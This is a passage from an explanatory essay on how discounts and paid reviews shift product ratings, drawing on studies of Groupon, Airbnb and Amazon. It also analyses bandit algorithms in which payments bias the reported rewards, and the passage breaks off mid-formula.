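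The drop in ratings began on the day of the offer, so it can't be explained by the slow decline that often occurs as a business ages. Ratings then recovered slowly and dropped again about six months later, when many vouchers were about to expire and customers hurried to use them. Once the vouchers had expired, ratings recovered again.

The 0.46-star gap probably overstates the effect of using a voucher, because it compares reviews that mention Groupon with reviews that don't. A customer whom the staff treated badly over a voucher will mention it, while a contented one may write only about the food. Only about half of the extra reviews after an offer mentioned Groupon, so the comparison group probably includes many voucher users. A comparison that doesn't depend on whether reviews mention Groupon gives a smaller figure. A business's average rating fell by 0.12 stars between the 90 days before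 the offer and the 90 days after it, compared with 0.02 around an arbitrary date among 4,037 businesses without an offer. The difference of 0.10 includes ratings from customers who paid full price, so it understates the change among voucher users.

Byers and colleagues tested several explanations, including that bargain hunters are harsh critics. At businesses that had not run a Groupon offer in the sample, Groupon users gave fewer one-star and fewer five-star ratings than other people, and were not much more critical on average.

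Their own explanation is that the other reviews are too high, because some come from friends of the business or from people it has paid, while voucher users are real customers. Yelp's filter for suspicious reviews did remove a smaller share of Groupon users' reviews, about 11% compared with 15% for other people. But inflated praise can hardly account for most of the gap, as the averages for three groups of reviews of Groupon businesses suggest:

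| Reviewer | Mentions Groupon in this review | Average stars | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned Groupon | No | 3.76 | 176,653 |
| Mentioned Groupon elsewhere | No | 3.68 | 37,453 |
| Groupon user | Yes | 3.28 | 13,602 |

If Groupon users are real customers, the second row should contain few fake reviews, yet its average rating is 0.40 stars above the third row's. Part of that difference could arise because reviewers mention Groupon selectively. Bad visits could also contribute, since the third row has about as many five-star ratings as the second but many more ones and twos in place of threes and fours. Most voucher visits seem to have gone normally, but an unusually large minority went badly.

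Vouchers may lower ratings partly by getting people to try things they wouldn't otherwise choose. Among reviewers with at least ten reviews, 33% of the reviews that mentioned Groupon were the reviewer's only review of that type of business, compared with 16% of Groupon users' other reviews. Someone who tries her first Peruvian restaurant because it is half price is more likely to dislike Peruvian food than someone who would have gone anyway.

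Poor service may be another reason for the drop in ratings. The gap between voucher reviews and other reviews was very large at a small number of businesses, which is consistent with a few merchants treating voucher customers worse. In a well-known case from 2011, customers with a Groupon for FTD Flowers found that the site charged them much more than everyone else for the same flowers. Byers and colleagues concluded that bad businesses explain only a limited part of the drop.

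### What decides the direction

Changes in service that accompany a discount can also raise or lower the rating. If a host cuts the price and works harder to win good reviews, the better service adds to the value-for-money effect. If a restaurant sells more half-price dinners than its kitchen can handle, the worse service counteracts that effect, and full-price diners may get worse service too.

A low price can also make people easier to please if they expect less from something cheap. But if a restaurant advertises an $80 dinner for $40, they may still expect an $80 dinner. Luca and Reshef found that cheap and expensive restaurants have similar distributions of ratings. This could be because diners subtract the price from the quality of the food when they rate it, or because they expect better food where they pay more.

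The third influence is who buys. Carnehl, Stenzel and Schmidt (2022), in *Pricing for the Stars*, modelled how a high price leaves only the customers with a strong taste for the product, which on average improves its reviews. A discount does the opposite and brings in less enthusiastic buyers. To see how much this matters, add a term for taste to the formula:

R = q + v × t − w × p

Here t is the customer's personal taste for the product, measured by how many dollars it adds to what she would pay, and v is the number of stars that each of those dollars adds to her rating. Suppose tastes are spread evenly from $0 to $40, and at full price only people with a taste of at least $20 buy. Their average taste is $30. A $10 discount brings in everyone above $10, and the average falls to $25. The average taste of buyers falls by half the discount, so the average rating changes by

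w × d − v × d / 2.

The discount raises the average only if w is more than half of v. Carnehl and colleagues derive the same condition for their Airbnb hosts. When the average falls, no customer has become harsher. The result also doesn't depend on who chooses to leave a rating, because all buyers in this model are equally likely to leave one.

Zegners (2019), cited by Carnehl and colleagues, found that books offered for free on a self-publishing platform got more ratings but lower ones. A free book is the best possible value for money, but it also attracts readers who have little interest in it, and Zegners argues that this is why the ratings were lower.

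The same coupon can therefore have opposite effects on two products. Suppose a shop offers $15 off each of two products that have the same average rating at full price, and w is 0.02 for both. If v is 0.02 for the first product, its average rises by 0.15 stars. If v is 0.05 for the second, where personal taste matters more, its average falls by 0.075 stars. Even if the shop correctly subtracted the 0.30 stars that the lower price adds to each buyer's rating, the first product would still appear 0.225 stars better than the second.

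## How payment changes who leaves a rating

A discount changes who buys a product, while a payment for ratings changes which buyers rate it. Whether the payment raises or lowers the average rating depends on the opinions of the buyers who would not have left a rating without it.

### Who stays silent

People mostly write unpaid reviews when they feel strongly, for example because a product broke or a host was unusually kind. Someone whose headphones are fine has little reason to write one. Unpaid ratings therefore tend to follow a J shape, with many five-star ratings, a smaller peak at one star and few in between.

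Sites differ in whether happy or unhappy buyers are less likely to leave a review. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) studied 238,809 reviews from four large online retailers. Reviewers who went to the site on their own initiative gave 3.88 stars on average, while those responding to an email that asked them to review a recent purchase gave 4.3. When retailers began sending these emails, the overall average rose from 3.8 to 4.1, but the average among self-motivated reviewers stayed at about 3.8. The emails seem to have prompted reviews from satisfied buyers who would not otherwise have left one.

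Selection may not explain the whole 0.42-star gap. The retailers emailed only confirmed buyers, while almost none of the self-motivated reviews carried a "Verified Buyer" label, so some may have come from people who never bought the product. Also, only the self-motivated reviewers could see earlier ratings as they wrote. Still, if a retailer like these paid customers who otherwise wouldn't leave a rating, its average would probably rise even without drift.

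### The Airbnb coupon

Airbnb tested a payment for ratings on about 655,000 listings between April 2014 and May 2016. Fradkin and Holtz (2023) analysed the experiment in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* Both worked for Airbnb during part of the research. The detailed figures below come from their 2022 manuscript of the same title.

A listing entered the experiment if it had no reviews and a guest had not reviewed it eight or nine days after checking out. Airbnb randomly assigned these listings to two groups. In one group, the guest got the usual email reminder. In the other, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for leaving a review. The coupon was valid for a year on Airbnb stays that cost at least $75.

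The offer raised the review rate from 24.2% to 37.1%, an increase of 53%. Ratings of every kind became more common, but not equally so:

| Rating for the stay | Reminder only (% of stays) | Coupon offer (% of stays) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.42 | 0.62 | 48% |
| 2 stars | 0.45 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 3 stars | 1.40 | 2.84 | 103% |
| 4 stars | 6.71 | 11.35 | 69% |
| 5 stars | 15.21 | 21.49 | 41% |

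Three-star ratings doubled, while one-star and five-star ratings rose by less than half, as we would expect if guests with middling stays had been the least inclined to write. The extra ratings averaged about 4.28 stars, which lowered the overall average from 4.48 to 4.41.

The coupon appealed more to guests on a budget. Reviewed stays in the coupon group cost about $34 less on average than those in the reminder group, which averaged $639. The coupon group's reviewers don't seem to have been harsher raters in general, since those with a record on Airbnb had given five stars on earlier trips about as often as the reminder group's reviewers had.

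About 63% of guests offered the coupon still left no review, and stays that had led to a complaint to Airbnb were less likely to get one even when the guest could earn $25 for it. The paid average is therefore probably still higher than it would be if every guest had left a review. The experiment also excluded guests who reviewed promptly, so 4.48 is the average among slow reviewers who had received a reminder, not the average across all of Airbnb's unpaid reviews.

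### What the drop of 0.07 stars contains

Airbnb assigned guests to the two groups at random, so both groups had similar stays on average. The same isn't true of the guests who left ratings, because they chose to do so, and Airbnb has no ratings from the others. The drop of 0.07 stars could therefore come from a change in who rated, how they rated, or both.

Fradkin and Holtz assume, when they estimate the effect of an extra review, that the coupon didn't change the reviews of guests who would have written one anyway. A small violation of that assumption would matter a lot. If the coupon put nobody off, about 65% of the raters in the coupon group would have rated without it, and the coupon brought in the other 35%. Call the drift δ, and suppose it was the same for everyone. The guests whom the coupon brought in would then have given, unpaid, an average of

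4.28 − 2.9 × δ.

If gratitude added 0.1 stars to every paid rating, these guests' ratings would have averaged about 3.99 without it, half a star below the others. If the coupon instead annoyed guests and lowered every rating by 0.07 stars, these guests would have been no less satisfied than the rest. The greater increase in three-star ratings makes the second explanation less likely, but the ratings alone can't rule it out.

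Fradkin and Holtz partly addressed this problem by looking at how later guests rated the same listings. After a first rating of five stars, the next rating averaged 4.66 stars in the reminder group and 4.64 in the coupon group, a tiny but statistically significant difference. Only about 29% of the five-star ratings in the coupon group were ones that guests would not have left without the coupon. If those ratings account for the whole difference, the next ratings for their listings averaged about 0.07 stars lower than those for other listings that started with five stars.

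Fradkin and Holtz conclude that five-star ratings in the coupon group were more inflated, even though the group's average rating was lower. Drift could explain this if some guests gave five stars instead of four in return for the coupon. Selection could also explain it, because a guest who gives five stars only after an offer of $25 may have had a duller stay than one who does so unprompted, even if the money didn't change her rating. Fradkin and Holtz advise caution because this test compares only listings that got a review, and those may differ in other ways.

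### Bookings and later stays

A review that the coupon brought in raised a listing's page views by about 7% and its bookings by about 9% over the next 120 days, apparently because Airbnb's search page showed how many reviews each listing had. But the new bookings were for shorter stays, and Fradkin and Holtz found no detectable change in nights sold or revenue. Their estimate rules out an increase in nights of more than 8% per extra review. They guess that the programme cost Airbnb around $250,000.

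One reason for the weak effect is that most listings would soon have gotten a review without the coupon. The typical listing in the reminder group got its first review only six days later than its counterpart in the coupon group. Airbnb also hid a listing's star average until it had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star, so a single rating seldom changed what the next guest saw. And since a listing can host only one party a night, more interest can't always lead to more sales. The program also couldn't help listings that nobody would book without a review, because a guest had to stay before Airbnb could offer the coupon.

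According to the published version, the quality of later transactions fell, although Airbnb had hoped that more information would help guests choose better. Guests who stayed at listings in the coupon group during the following year complained no more often than other guests, but their ratings were 0.006 stars lower. Over the year after their stay, they also booked about 0.08 fewer nights on Airbnb, on a base of 5.6, or 0.05 fewer after adjustment for the type of guest and trip.

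The bookings are better evidence than the ratings, because some of these later guests also received the coupon offer, which itself lowers average ratings. An earlier draft, *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021), reports the same estimates but describes the effect on the quality of matches as negligible. The estimates are so small that the draft's wording seems more accurate. The experiment does establish fairly firmly that the coupon didn't improve later stays.

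### Why the average fell on Airbnb and rose on Amazon

Amazon reviewers who received free products gave higher ratings than ordinary buyers. They could return the seller's favor with praise and hope for more products. Airbnb hosts, however, gave guests nothing extra. The coupon came from Airbnb, which offered the same one for any review and had little to gain from praise for a particular host. Fradkin and Holtz make this point in the 2021 draft, warning that a buyer may reciprocate a rebate from the seller with a kinder review.

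Airbnb's coupon went to guests who had already chosen and paid for their stay, so the extra ratings came from customers whose opinions Airbnb was missing. Amazon's sellers recruited reviewers who might never have bought the product otherwise, so their ratings don't show what buyers who don't leave ratings think.

Even if a platform pays its own customers for ratings, the average can rise or fall, because customers who don't leave ratings unprompted may be more or less satisfied than those who do. At Airbnb, these silent guests were less satisfied. At the retailers that Askalidis and Malthouse studied, silent buyers seem to have been more satisfied than those who wrote unprompted, so a coupon like Airbnb's might have raised the average there.

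Airbnb and Amazon differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. A shop that wants to predict the effect of its own coupon would learn most from finding out what customers who don't leave ratings think.

### Unpaid ratings that follow paid ones

Paid ratings may also affect later unpaid ratings, and one possible cause is disappointment. Inflated ratings on Amazon seem to have attracted buyers who then complained. Inflated ratings can also lead people who would have bought the product anyway to expect more than they get.

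Suspicion is another possible cause. A buyer who comes back to write her review and sees that someone else got the product for free may decide that the seller is manipulating the ratings, and rate the product lower to compensate.

Zhao (2022), in *Essays on the Impact of Electronic Word-of-Mouth Dynamics on Consumer Behavior*, looked for such effects in Amazon reviews of beauty products from before mid-2014. She matched 266 products that had received a disclosed free-product review with 266 similar products that had not, and compared how their organic ratings changed. After the first free-product review, organic ratings fell by 0.044 stars relative to the matched products, a drop barely distinguishable from zero (standard error 0.022). In a separate analysis of only the products with free-product reviews, the drop faded after about 50 days.

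Two results suggest that suspicion, not just disappointment, lowered the ratings. Organic ratings were already lower within five days of the paid review, when many of the reviewers had probably ordered before it appeared. Zhao also found no drop after unpaid reviews that resembled the paid ones but had no disclosure. But sellers choose when to give products away, and a seller who expects problems may do it just before ratings would have fallen anyway. Matching products on their past ratings only partly corrects for this.

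Zhao therefore ran an experiment that ruled out any effect of timing. She asked 257 people to imagine that they had bought a Bluetooth speaker, which turned out to be either good or bad. They then read one favourable review, with or without a note that the reviewer had received the speaker for free, and wrote their own. Those who saw the note gave 2.91 stars on average, compared with 3.09 for the others, and found the favourable review less credible. They were no less willing to post a review. Since participants read the favourable review only after learning how the speaker performed, it couldn't have raised their expectations. However, the difference in stars fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066), and participants only imagined using the speaker.

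Zhao gives an example of how this could work against a seller. A product has eight reviews averaging 4.15 stars, and one paid five-star review raises the average by about 0.1. She calculates that five later organic reviews would cancel the gain, which is about right if each is 0.18 stars lower, as in her experiment. If each is 0.044 stars lower, as in actual Amazon ratings, it would take about 19 reviews, and the effect might fade before that many arrived.

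If paid reviews depress later organic ratings, banning paid reviews should raise those ratings. Park, Aziz and Lee tested this with Amazon's ban of October 2016. They trained a language model to recognise disclosures of payment and used it to find products for which at least a tenth of the reviews were paid. They then took about 320 of these products and forecast how their unpaid reviews would have developed without the ban, using data from thousands of products that had never had paid reviews. Finally, they compared the forecast with the actual unpaid reviews.

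Unpaid ratings fell after the ban. The drop was 0.035 stars over the first eight weeks, which could easily be chance, but it was statistically significant over 16 weeks (0.077 stars) and 24 weeks (0.068 stars). Unpaid reviews also became about 11 words shorter. These products received about 20% more unpaid reviews during the first eight weeks, but that increase didn't last.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhao's result. Park, Aziz and Lee suggest that people who had received free products may have felt less obliged to be positive once the deals ended. They cite Qiao and colleagues (2020), who found that reviewers went on to write more positive *unpaid* reviews after receiving incentives. Undisclosed payments could also contribute. The language model identifies paid reviews by their disclosures, so it counts a paid review without one as unpaid. If the ban also ended some of those deals, the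 "unpaid" average would fall even if ordinary buyers hadn't changed their minds.

The two studies also cover different years and products, and one measured the effect of a first paid review while the other measured the effect of removing many. We can't yet say with confidence whether paid reviews raise or lower the organic ratings around them. Both field estimates are below 0.1 stars, less than the 0.17 stars that Amazon's top reviewers added to their own ratings when they got a product for free.

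### What a learning system receives

Discarding the paid ratings before using the rest as rewards would have wasted data on Airbnb. Some guests who left a rating in the coupon group would have responded to a plain reminder, and no record shows which ones. For each rating that Airbnb could get only by paying, discarding them all would lose about two that it could have had for free. Guests with middling stays would also be underrepresented again.

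Keeping paid ratings and trusting them fully can be just as bad as discarding them. A coupon can make the sample of raters more representative and still move the average rating further from the truth, if it biases the ratings people give by more than it reduces selection bias.

Airbnb's coupon also raised the share of new listings whose first stay in the experiment earned three stars or fewer, from 2.3% to 4.2%. A greedy learner that dropped a listing after one such rating would therefore have dropped nearly twice as many with the coupon.

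Most of those listings were probably better than their first rating suggested. In the reminder group, listings that started with one star got an average of 4.09 from their next reviewer, compared with 4.66 for those that started with five. So a four-star gap in the first rating predicted a gap of just over half a star in the next. This comparison leaves out listings that never got another review, which may have been worse. Even so, a learning system that treats a single first rating as an accurate measure of quality will give it too much weight, whether or not somebody paid for the rating.

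A learner can't determine from a "paid" label alone whether to adjust a rating up or down. It would have to add about 0.07 stars to the average of an Airbnb listing in the coupon group to compare it with one in the reminder group, but subtract about 0.17 stars from a top Amazon reviewer's rating of a free product to compare it with her other ratings.

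## A bandit model in which payment shifts the reward

A platform that can't tell whether payment raises or lowers its ratings may pass them to its learning algorithm uncorrected. Liu and colleagues analyzed how a bandit algorithm performs in this situation, assuming that payment can only raise a rating. Every player in their model reports a reward, so there is no selection effect and drift is the only error. If drift shrinks to zero as the payment does, regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, though it can be several times larger than without drift.

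### One round of the model

Each arm has a true mean that nobody knows, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. On a five-star scale, a difference of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 0.4 stars. A round goes as follows:

1. The principal picks an arm, using one of the rules described below.
2. If this arm is also the greedy choice, the player pulls it without payment and reports the true reward.
3. If it isn't, the principal pays the usual compensation, x, which is the gap between the two arms' recorded averages.
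4. The paid player reports the true reward plus a drift f(x), and the principal adds this sum to the arm's record.

Liu and colleagues assume that a larger payment never causes less drift, that there is no drift without a payment (f(0) = 0), and that the slope of f is at most some number l. A payment of x therefore adds at most l × x to the reported reward. The function can change from round to round, since customers may react differently, as long as its slope never exceeds l. The principal knows what it paid but not f, so it can't work out how much of a report is drift. The players can't either, and they choose using the same drifted averages.

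Suppose the leading headphones have a recorded average of 0.9 (4.6 stars), and the principal wants a customer to try a pair that averages 0.8 (4.2 stars). The principal pays her 0.1. If l is 0.5, she adds at most 0.05 (0.2 stars) to her report.

An l of 1 can mean that a customer gives price the same weight when she rates as when she buys. Suppose she does both by value for money, R = q − w × p, with w at 0.02 stars per dollar. She then needs a $15 discount before she will accept headphones rated 0.3 stars lower, and the same $15 adds 0.3 stars to her rating. Her drift equals her compensation, so l is 1. If price matters less to her when she rates than when she buys, l is below 1.

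The assumptions exclude coupons that lower ratings, and also a thank-you effect that is equally large for every coupon, however small.

### Three rules for picking an arm

The principal needs a rule for trying every arm often enough without wasting many rounds on bad ones. Liu and colleagues analyse three standard rules.

*UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, gives each arm a score and picks the arm with the highest one. The score is the recorded average plus a bonus for uncertainty,

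√(2 log t / n),

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often players have tried the arm. In round 1,000, an arm with 10 tries gets a bonus of about 1.18 and an arm with 500 tries gets 0.17. The little-tried arm will therefore get its turn even if its average is far lower. Because log t keeps growing slowly, the bonus of a neglected arm creeps up until UCB picks it again.

*Epsilon-greedy* makes the greedy choice in most rounds and picks an arm at random in the others. The chance of a random pick in round t is the smaller of 1 and cK/t, where K is the number of arms and c is a constant that the principal sets. Random picks become rarer over time, and each arm gets roughly c × log T of them in T rounds.

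*Thompson sampling* draws a random number for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. In Liu and colleagues' version, each draw comes from a bell curve centred on the arm's recorded average, with variance 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the arm has been tried. The standard deviation is 0.5 after 3 tries and 0.1 after 99. So an arm with few ratings has a fair chance of a high draw, but an arm with many ratings and a low average is rarely picked.

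### Why UCB still finds the best arm

The proof for UCB starts from a limit on what the principal can ever pay. UCB picks an arm other than the greedy choice only if its score, average plus bonus, is at least as high as the greedy arm's. The greedy arm has the higher average, so the picked arm must make up the difference with its larger bonus. The payment is that difference in averages, so it can't exceed the picked arm's bonus:

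x ≤ √(2 log t / n).

Payments therefore have to shrink as an arm receives more ratings. In round 20,000, the principal pays at most 0.45 for an arm with 100 ratings and at most 0.11 for one with 1,600.

Each payment adds at most l times its size to the report. Summing over all n tries of an arm gives a total drift of at most

l × √(2 log t) × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n) ≤ 2l × √(2n log t),

because the sum in brackets is at most 2√n. Dividing by n shows that the average drift is at most 2l × √(2 log t / n), which is 2l times the arm's current bonus. For an arm that players try in a fixed share of all rounds, this goes to zero.

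The last step asks when UCB can still pick a worse arm. Write Δ for the gap between the best arm's true mean and the worse arm's. Without drift, an arm's average will almost always lie within one bonus of its true mean. (Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, puts the chance of a larger error in either direction at no more than 1/t⁴.) So the worse arm's score exceeds its true mean by at most one bonus for luck, 2l bonuses for drift and one bonus that UCB adds itself. The best arm's score is at least its true mean, since its own bonus covers any bad luck and drift can only raise it. UCB can therefore pick the worse arm only while 2(l + 1) of the worse arm's bonuses add up to at least Δ. Solving for n gives

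n ≤ 8(l + 1)² log T / Δ²,

plus a constant for the rare rounds in which an average strays further.

With l = 0, this is the usual UCB bound of 8 log T / Δ², which Wang and Huang use in their model without drift. With l = 1, the factor (l + 1)² makes the bound on the number of wasted rounds four times as large. For a gap of 0.2 and 20,000 rounds, it rises from about 1,980 to about 7,920. Each wasted round adds 0.2 to the regret, so the bound on regret from this arm rises from roughly 400 to 1,580. With l = 0.5, both bounds would be 2.25 times their values at l = 0.

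Total compensation grows more slowly with l. The principal pays at most one bonus per try, and adding up the bonuses over the tries that the bound allows limits the compensation for a worse arm to 8(l + 1) log T / Δ. Raising l from 0 to 1 only doubles this limit, because the extra tries come late, when payments are small.

The principal may also have to pay for the best arm if it has an unlucky start. Wang and Huang showed that these payments stop once the best arm is the most-tried arm. The most-tried arm has the smallest bonus, so it can have the highest score only if it also has the highest recorded average. In that case, it is the greedy choice and needs no payment. This argument uses only recorded averages, so it also holds with drift. Until the best arm becomes the most-tried arm, drift helps it, because each payment for it raises an average that was too low.

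Wang and Huang proved that any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T must, in some bandit problems, make payments that grow at least as fast as log T. Liu and colleagues note that the corresponding limit for drifted ratings is unknown, but argue that it can't be lower because their model includes zero drift as a special case. That argument holds for a rule that has to work whatever the drift, but it doesn't settle how little a principal could pay if l were known to be positive.

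### Averages that stay too high

The best arm's drift fades because most of its ratings are eventually unpaid. The other arms' drift does not fade, because the principal has to pay for every try of them once the best arm leads.

Take a best arm with a true mean of 0.9 and a worse arm with a true mean of 0.7, and let the drift be as large as the model allows with l = 1. Suppose the worse arm's recorded average has reached 0.8. The principal now pays 0.1 for each try, and the player reports 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 on average. The record stays at 0.8. If it were lower, the payment and the drift would be larger and push it up, and if it were higher, they would be smaller and let it fall. In general, the recorded gap settles near

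Δ / (l + 1).

This is consistent with the proof. UCB tries a worse arm only about log T times, so the bound on its average drift levels off instead of falling to zero. The bound only has to become small enough for UCB to distinguish the arms.

The shrunken gap also explains why l + 1 appears squared. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. An l of 1 halves the visible gap, so UCB needs about four times as many ratings to detect it. The factor of four therefore reflects a real effect of drift, not just a loose bound in the proof.

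This hardly matters in the long run for a shop that only wants to sell its best product, but it matters more for a shop that displays the averages or ranks all its products by them. In the example, customers would see the two products 0.4 stars apart when the true difference is 0.8. The ranking below the top product can also be wrong if some products' ratings drift more than others. A product with a true mean of 0.7 and no drift stays at 0.7, while one with a true mean of 0.6 and an l of 1 settles at 0.75 and overtakes it. Park and colleagues found that free products on Amazon gained most when they were of low quality, which suggests that this could happen.

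Drift benefits the principal in one way, by shrinking the recorded gap and therefore the payment. In the example, each try of the worse arm costs 0.1 instead of 0.2. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could exploit drifted ratings to save on compensation. The standard payment rule in their model already does this to some extent, although UCB loses part of the saving because it pays more often.

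### Why the other two rules depend less on drift

Under epsilon-greedy, the principal pays only in rounds with a random pick, and when those rounds occur doesn't depend on the ratings. Over a long run, an arm almost certainly gets no more than m = (c + √(3c)) × (log T + 1) random picks. Liu and colleagues assume here that reports stay between 0 and 1 even with drift, so no payment exceeds 1 and no drift exceeds l. The total drift on an arm is then at most l × m, and its average drift over n tries is at most l × m / n. After 3 × l × m / Δ tries, the average drift is below a third of the gap Δ. That leaves a third of the gap for random error in each of the two averages.

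Doubling l therefore doubles the number of tries needed to bring the average drift down to a given level. Under UCB, the bound on average drift falls only with the square root of n, so doubling l requires four times as many tries to reach the same bound. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. Drift raises an arm's average, which makes UCB pick the arm more often, which leads to more payments and more drift. Epsilon-greedy breaks the loop because raising an arm's average doesn't increase how often it is picked at random.

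Their bound on epsilon-greedy's total compensation also includes a factor of max(l, 1). This factor seems unnecessary because, if no single payment exceeds 1, the total paid for an arm can't exceed the number of times the algorithm picks it at random, however large the drift.

The guarantee requires c to be at least 36/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. The principal would therefore have to know that gap in advance, and a small gap requires a lot of random exploration. With nine arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, c must be at least 360, so the principal has to pick at random for at least the first 3,240 rounds. The proof appears to need 36/Δ² instead, which would extend the random phase to at least 32,400 rounds.

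Thompson sampling leads to a payment when an arm with a lower average gets the highest draw, which becomes rarer as the bell curves narrow. Liu and colleagues bound the expected number of paid tries of an arm by 2 log T / D², where D is the smallest difference that ever occurs between two unequal recorded averages. The bound doesn't contain l, so total drift is again at most l times a fixed number, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to l.

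This is the least secure of the three results. D has to be a fixed number, but recorded averages change with every rating and can come arbitrarily close to each other, and the bound becomes useless when they do. The proof also seems to be mistaken in treating the chance of a paid try as if it depended only on how many ratings the paid arm has, because the leading arm's curve matters too. If the leader has few ratings, its curve is wide and the number drawn from it will often be low, so the principal may have to pay more often than the bound allows. The conclusion may still be correct, because payments between two close averages are tiny and cause little drift, but it needs a different argument. Even where the bound holds, it multiplies one of its main terms by about 240,000, so it can't be used to forecast results for any real shop.

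Wang and Huang had earlier found it difficult to bound payments under Thompson sampling, so they changed the rule. Their version alternates greedy rounds, which require no payment, with rounds of Thompson sampling. The leading arm keeps collecting ratings, so its curve narrows too. In their simulations, which had no drift, the modified rule produced less regret and lower payments than ordinary Thompson sampling.

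### The simulation

Liu and colleagues tried all three rules on invented data. Their nine arms have true means of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. Each reward is the arm's mean plus random noise with variance 1, and the drift is exactly l times the payment. Without payments, greedy players lose nearly 6,000 in 20,000 rounds. That is 0.3 per round, not much better than the 0.4 they would lose by choosing at random. With payments, the losses are far smaller:

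| l | UCB: regret | UCB: payments | Epsilon-greedy: regret | Epsilon-greedy: payments | Thompson: regret | Thompson: payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 349 | 277 | 160 | 186 | 25 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 523 | 376 | 260 | 168 | 37 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 615 | 408 | 266 | 103 | 46 | 23 |
| 1.1 | 854 | 423 | 317 | 115 | 75 | 25 |

Even the worst case, UCB with an l of 1.1, has about a seventh of the greedy players' regret. Adding the payments raises this to about a fifth.

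Liu and colleagues read the results as confirming that UCB is the rule most sensitive to drift. UCB's regret does rise the most in absolute terms, by about 500, compared with 157 for epsilon-greedy and 49 for Thompson sampling. In relative terms, Thompson sampling is the most sensitive, since its regret almost triples, while UCB's grows by a factor of about 2.5 and epsilon-greedy's doubles. A shop should still prefer Thompson sampling here because its regret is so low to begin with.

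The number of paid rounds fits the theory better. As l goes from 0 to 1.1, it rises from 1,225 to 3,374 for UCB but stays around 300 for epsilon-greedy. Thompson sampling pays in 58 to 131 rounds, more often when l is high. All three rules pay less per paid round when drift is strong, as we would expect if drift narrows the recorded gaps. The average payment falls from 0.23 to 0.13 under UCB, from 0.68 to 0.37 under epsilon-greedy and from 0.32 to 0.24 under Thompson sampling.

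The best arm's recorded average ended up within about 3% of its true mean in every run that Liu and colleagues report. They take this as evidence that drift does little harm to the estimates. But they report this error only for the best arm, where drift should fade, and not for the other eight, whose recorded averages should stay too high.

The theorems don't cover some of the set-up. They require rewards between 0 and 1, but noise with variance 1 often pushes a reward outside that range. UCB's bonus is too small for such noise, so the chance that an average is off by more than the bonus falls roughly as 1/t instead of 1/t⁴. Epsilon-greedy must also have explored much less than its theorem requires, because the 3,240 random rounds alone would have added about 1,300 to the regret, and the simulated total was at most 317.

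At this scale, the simulation results are better than the theorem guarantees. For nine arms with these means and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem caps UCB's regret over 20,000 rounds at about 2,200 without drift and 9,500 with an l of 1.1. The second cap is higher than what greedy players lost without any payment. The cap grows only logarithmically, while greedy players keep losing about 0.3 per round, so their loss eventually exceeds it. But a shop with 20,000 customers couldn't rely on the theorem alone.

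The broad pattern in the table is more reliable than any single entry, because Liu and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged and the results vary erratically. For example, epsilon-greedy's payments are 217 when l is 0.05 and 130 when l is 0.1. Wang and Huang, who used the same nine means, averaged their results over 1,000 runs.

Above all, the simulation used no real customers. Liu and colleagues chose the values of l rather than estimating them from people's ratings, and the works they cite for the claim that coupons raise ratings don't provide an estimate either. The simulation shows that the rules can tolerate drift of this form and size, but not that real drift has this form.

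### Changing quality and large catalogues

The model also assumes that an arm's true mean never changes. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, give the counterexample of a snow boot, which is worth more to Amazon in winter than in summer. They keep the same assumptions about payment-induced drift but let the means change, suddenly or gradually.

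For sudden jumps, the principal has to give ratings less weight as they age or use only those within a recent window. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of T instead of its logarithm, and no rule can do much better with such jumps. For gradual change, Chakraborty and Chen restart the selection rule at regular intervals, and regret grows roughly with T to the power 2/3. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would multiply these bounds by about 32 and 100, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas a logarithmic bound would only double.

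Forgetting also weakens the limit on drift. Payments shrink because an arm accumulates ratings, so a principal that discards ratings must keep exploring and paying. In the proof for the version with ageing weights, the bound on an arm's average drift no longer falls with the number of tries. The proof's next step seems to work only if l is small enough to keep that bound below the gap between the arms.

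Chakraborty and Chen tested the rules on synthetic data with two arms whose means, 0.99 and 0.01, changed places during 5,000 rounds. With a single swap, regret was 275 for ordinary UCB and 135 for the version with a recent window. Payments were higher with the window, at 53 compared with 42. The reported experiments vary the number of swaps but not the strength of the drift.

A different difficulty arises for a shop with millions of products, which can't get every one of them tried. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* deals with this by assuming that similar products have similar true means. It describes each product by d features, divides the range of possible products into small cells, and runs UCB on one representative from each cell. Small cells contain more similar products but leave more arms to try, so the best cell size depends on T. With the right size, regret and total compensation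 both grow roughly as

T^((d + 1)/(d + 2)).

With two features the exponent is 3/4, and going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies the bound by about 180. With ten features the exponent is 11/12 and the multiplier is about 560, not far from the thousand we would get without any learning. If the best product depends on the customer, her features count towards d as well. Drift changes only the constants in these bounds, because the model again assumes that drift disappears as the payment goes to zero.

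## When the shift does not fade

In Liu and colleagues' model, the principal pays the gap between two recorded averages. The payment shrinks as a worse arm's average approaches the leading arm's and reaches zero when the two are equal, so drift can't keep the worse arm's average above the leader's for long. Shops rarely set coupons that way. A typical coupon takes the same amount off the price whatever the ratings are, so the drift it causes may not fade.

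### A coupon of fixed size

A shop sells two products with true averages of 4.3 and 4.0 stars. The better one has so many organic ratings that its recorded average stays at 4.3. The shop gives 200 buyers of the worse one a coupon that adds the same drift to each of their ratings. If the drift is 0.48 stars, the gap between paid and verified reviews on Amazon, the worse product's recorded average rises to 4.48, and customers who follow the ratings switch to it.

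Once the coupon ends, new buyers rate the worse product 4.0 on average. After n organic ratings its average is

(200 × 4.48 + n × 4.0) / (200 + n),

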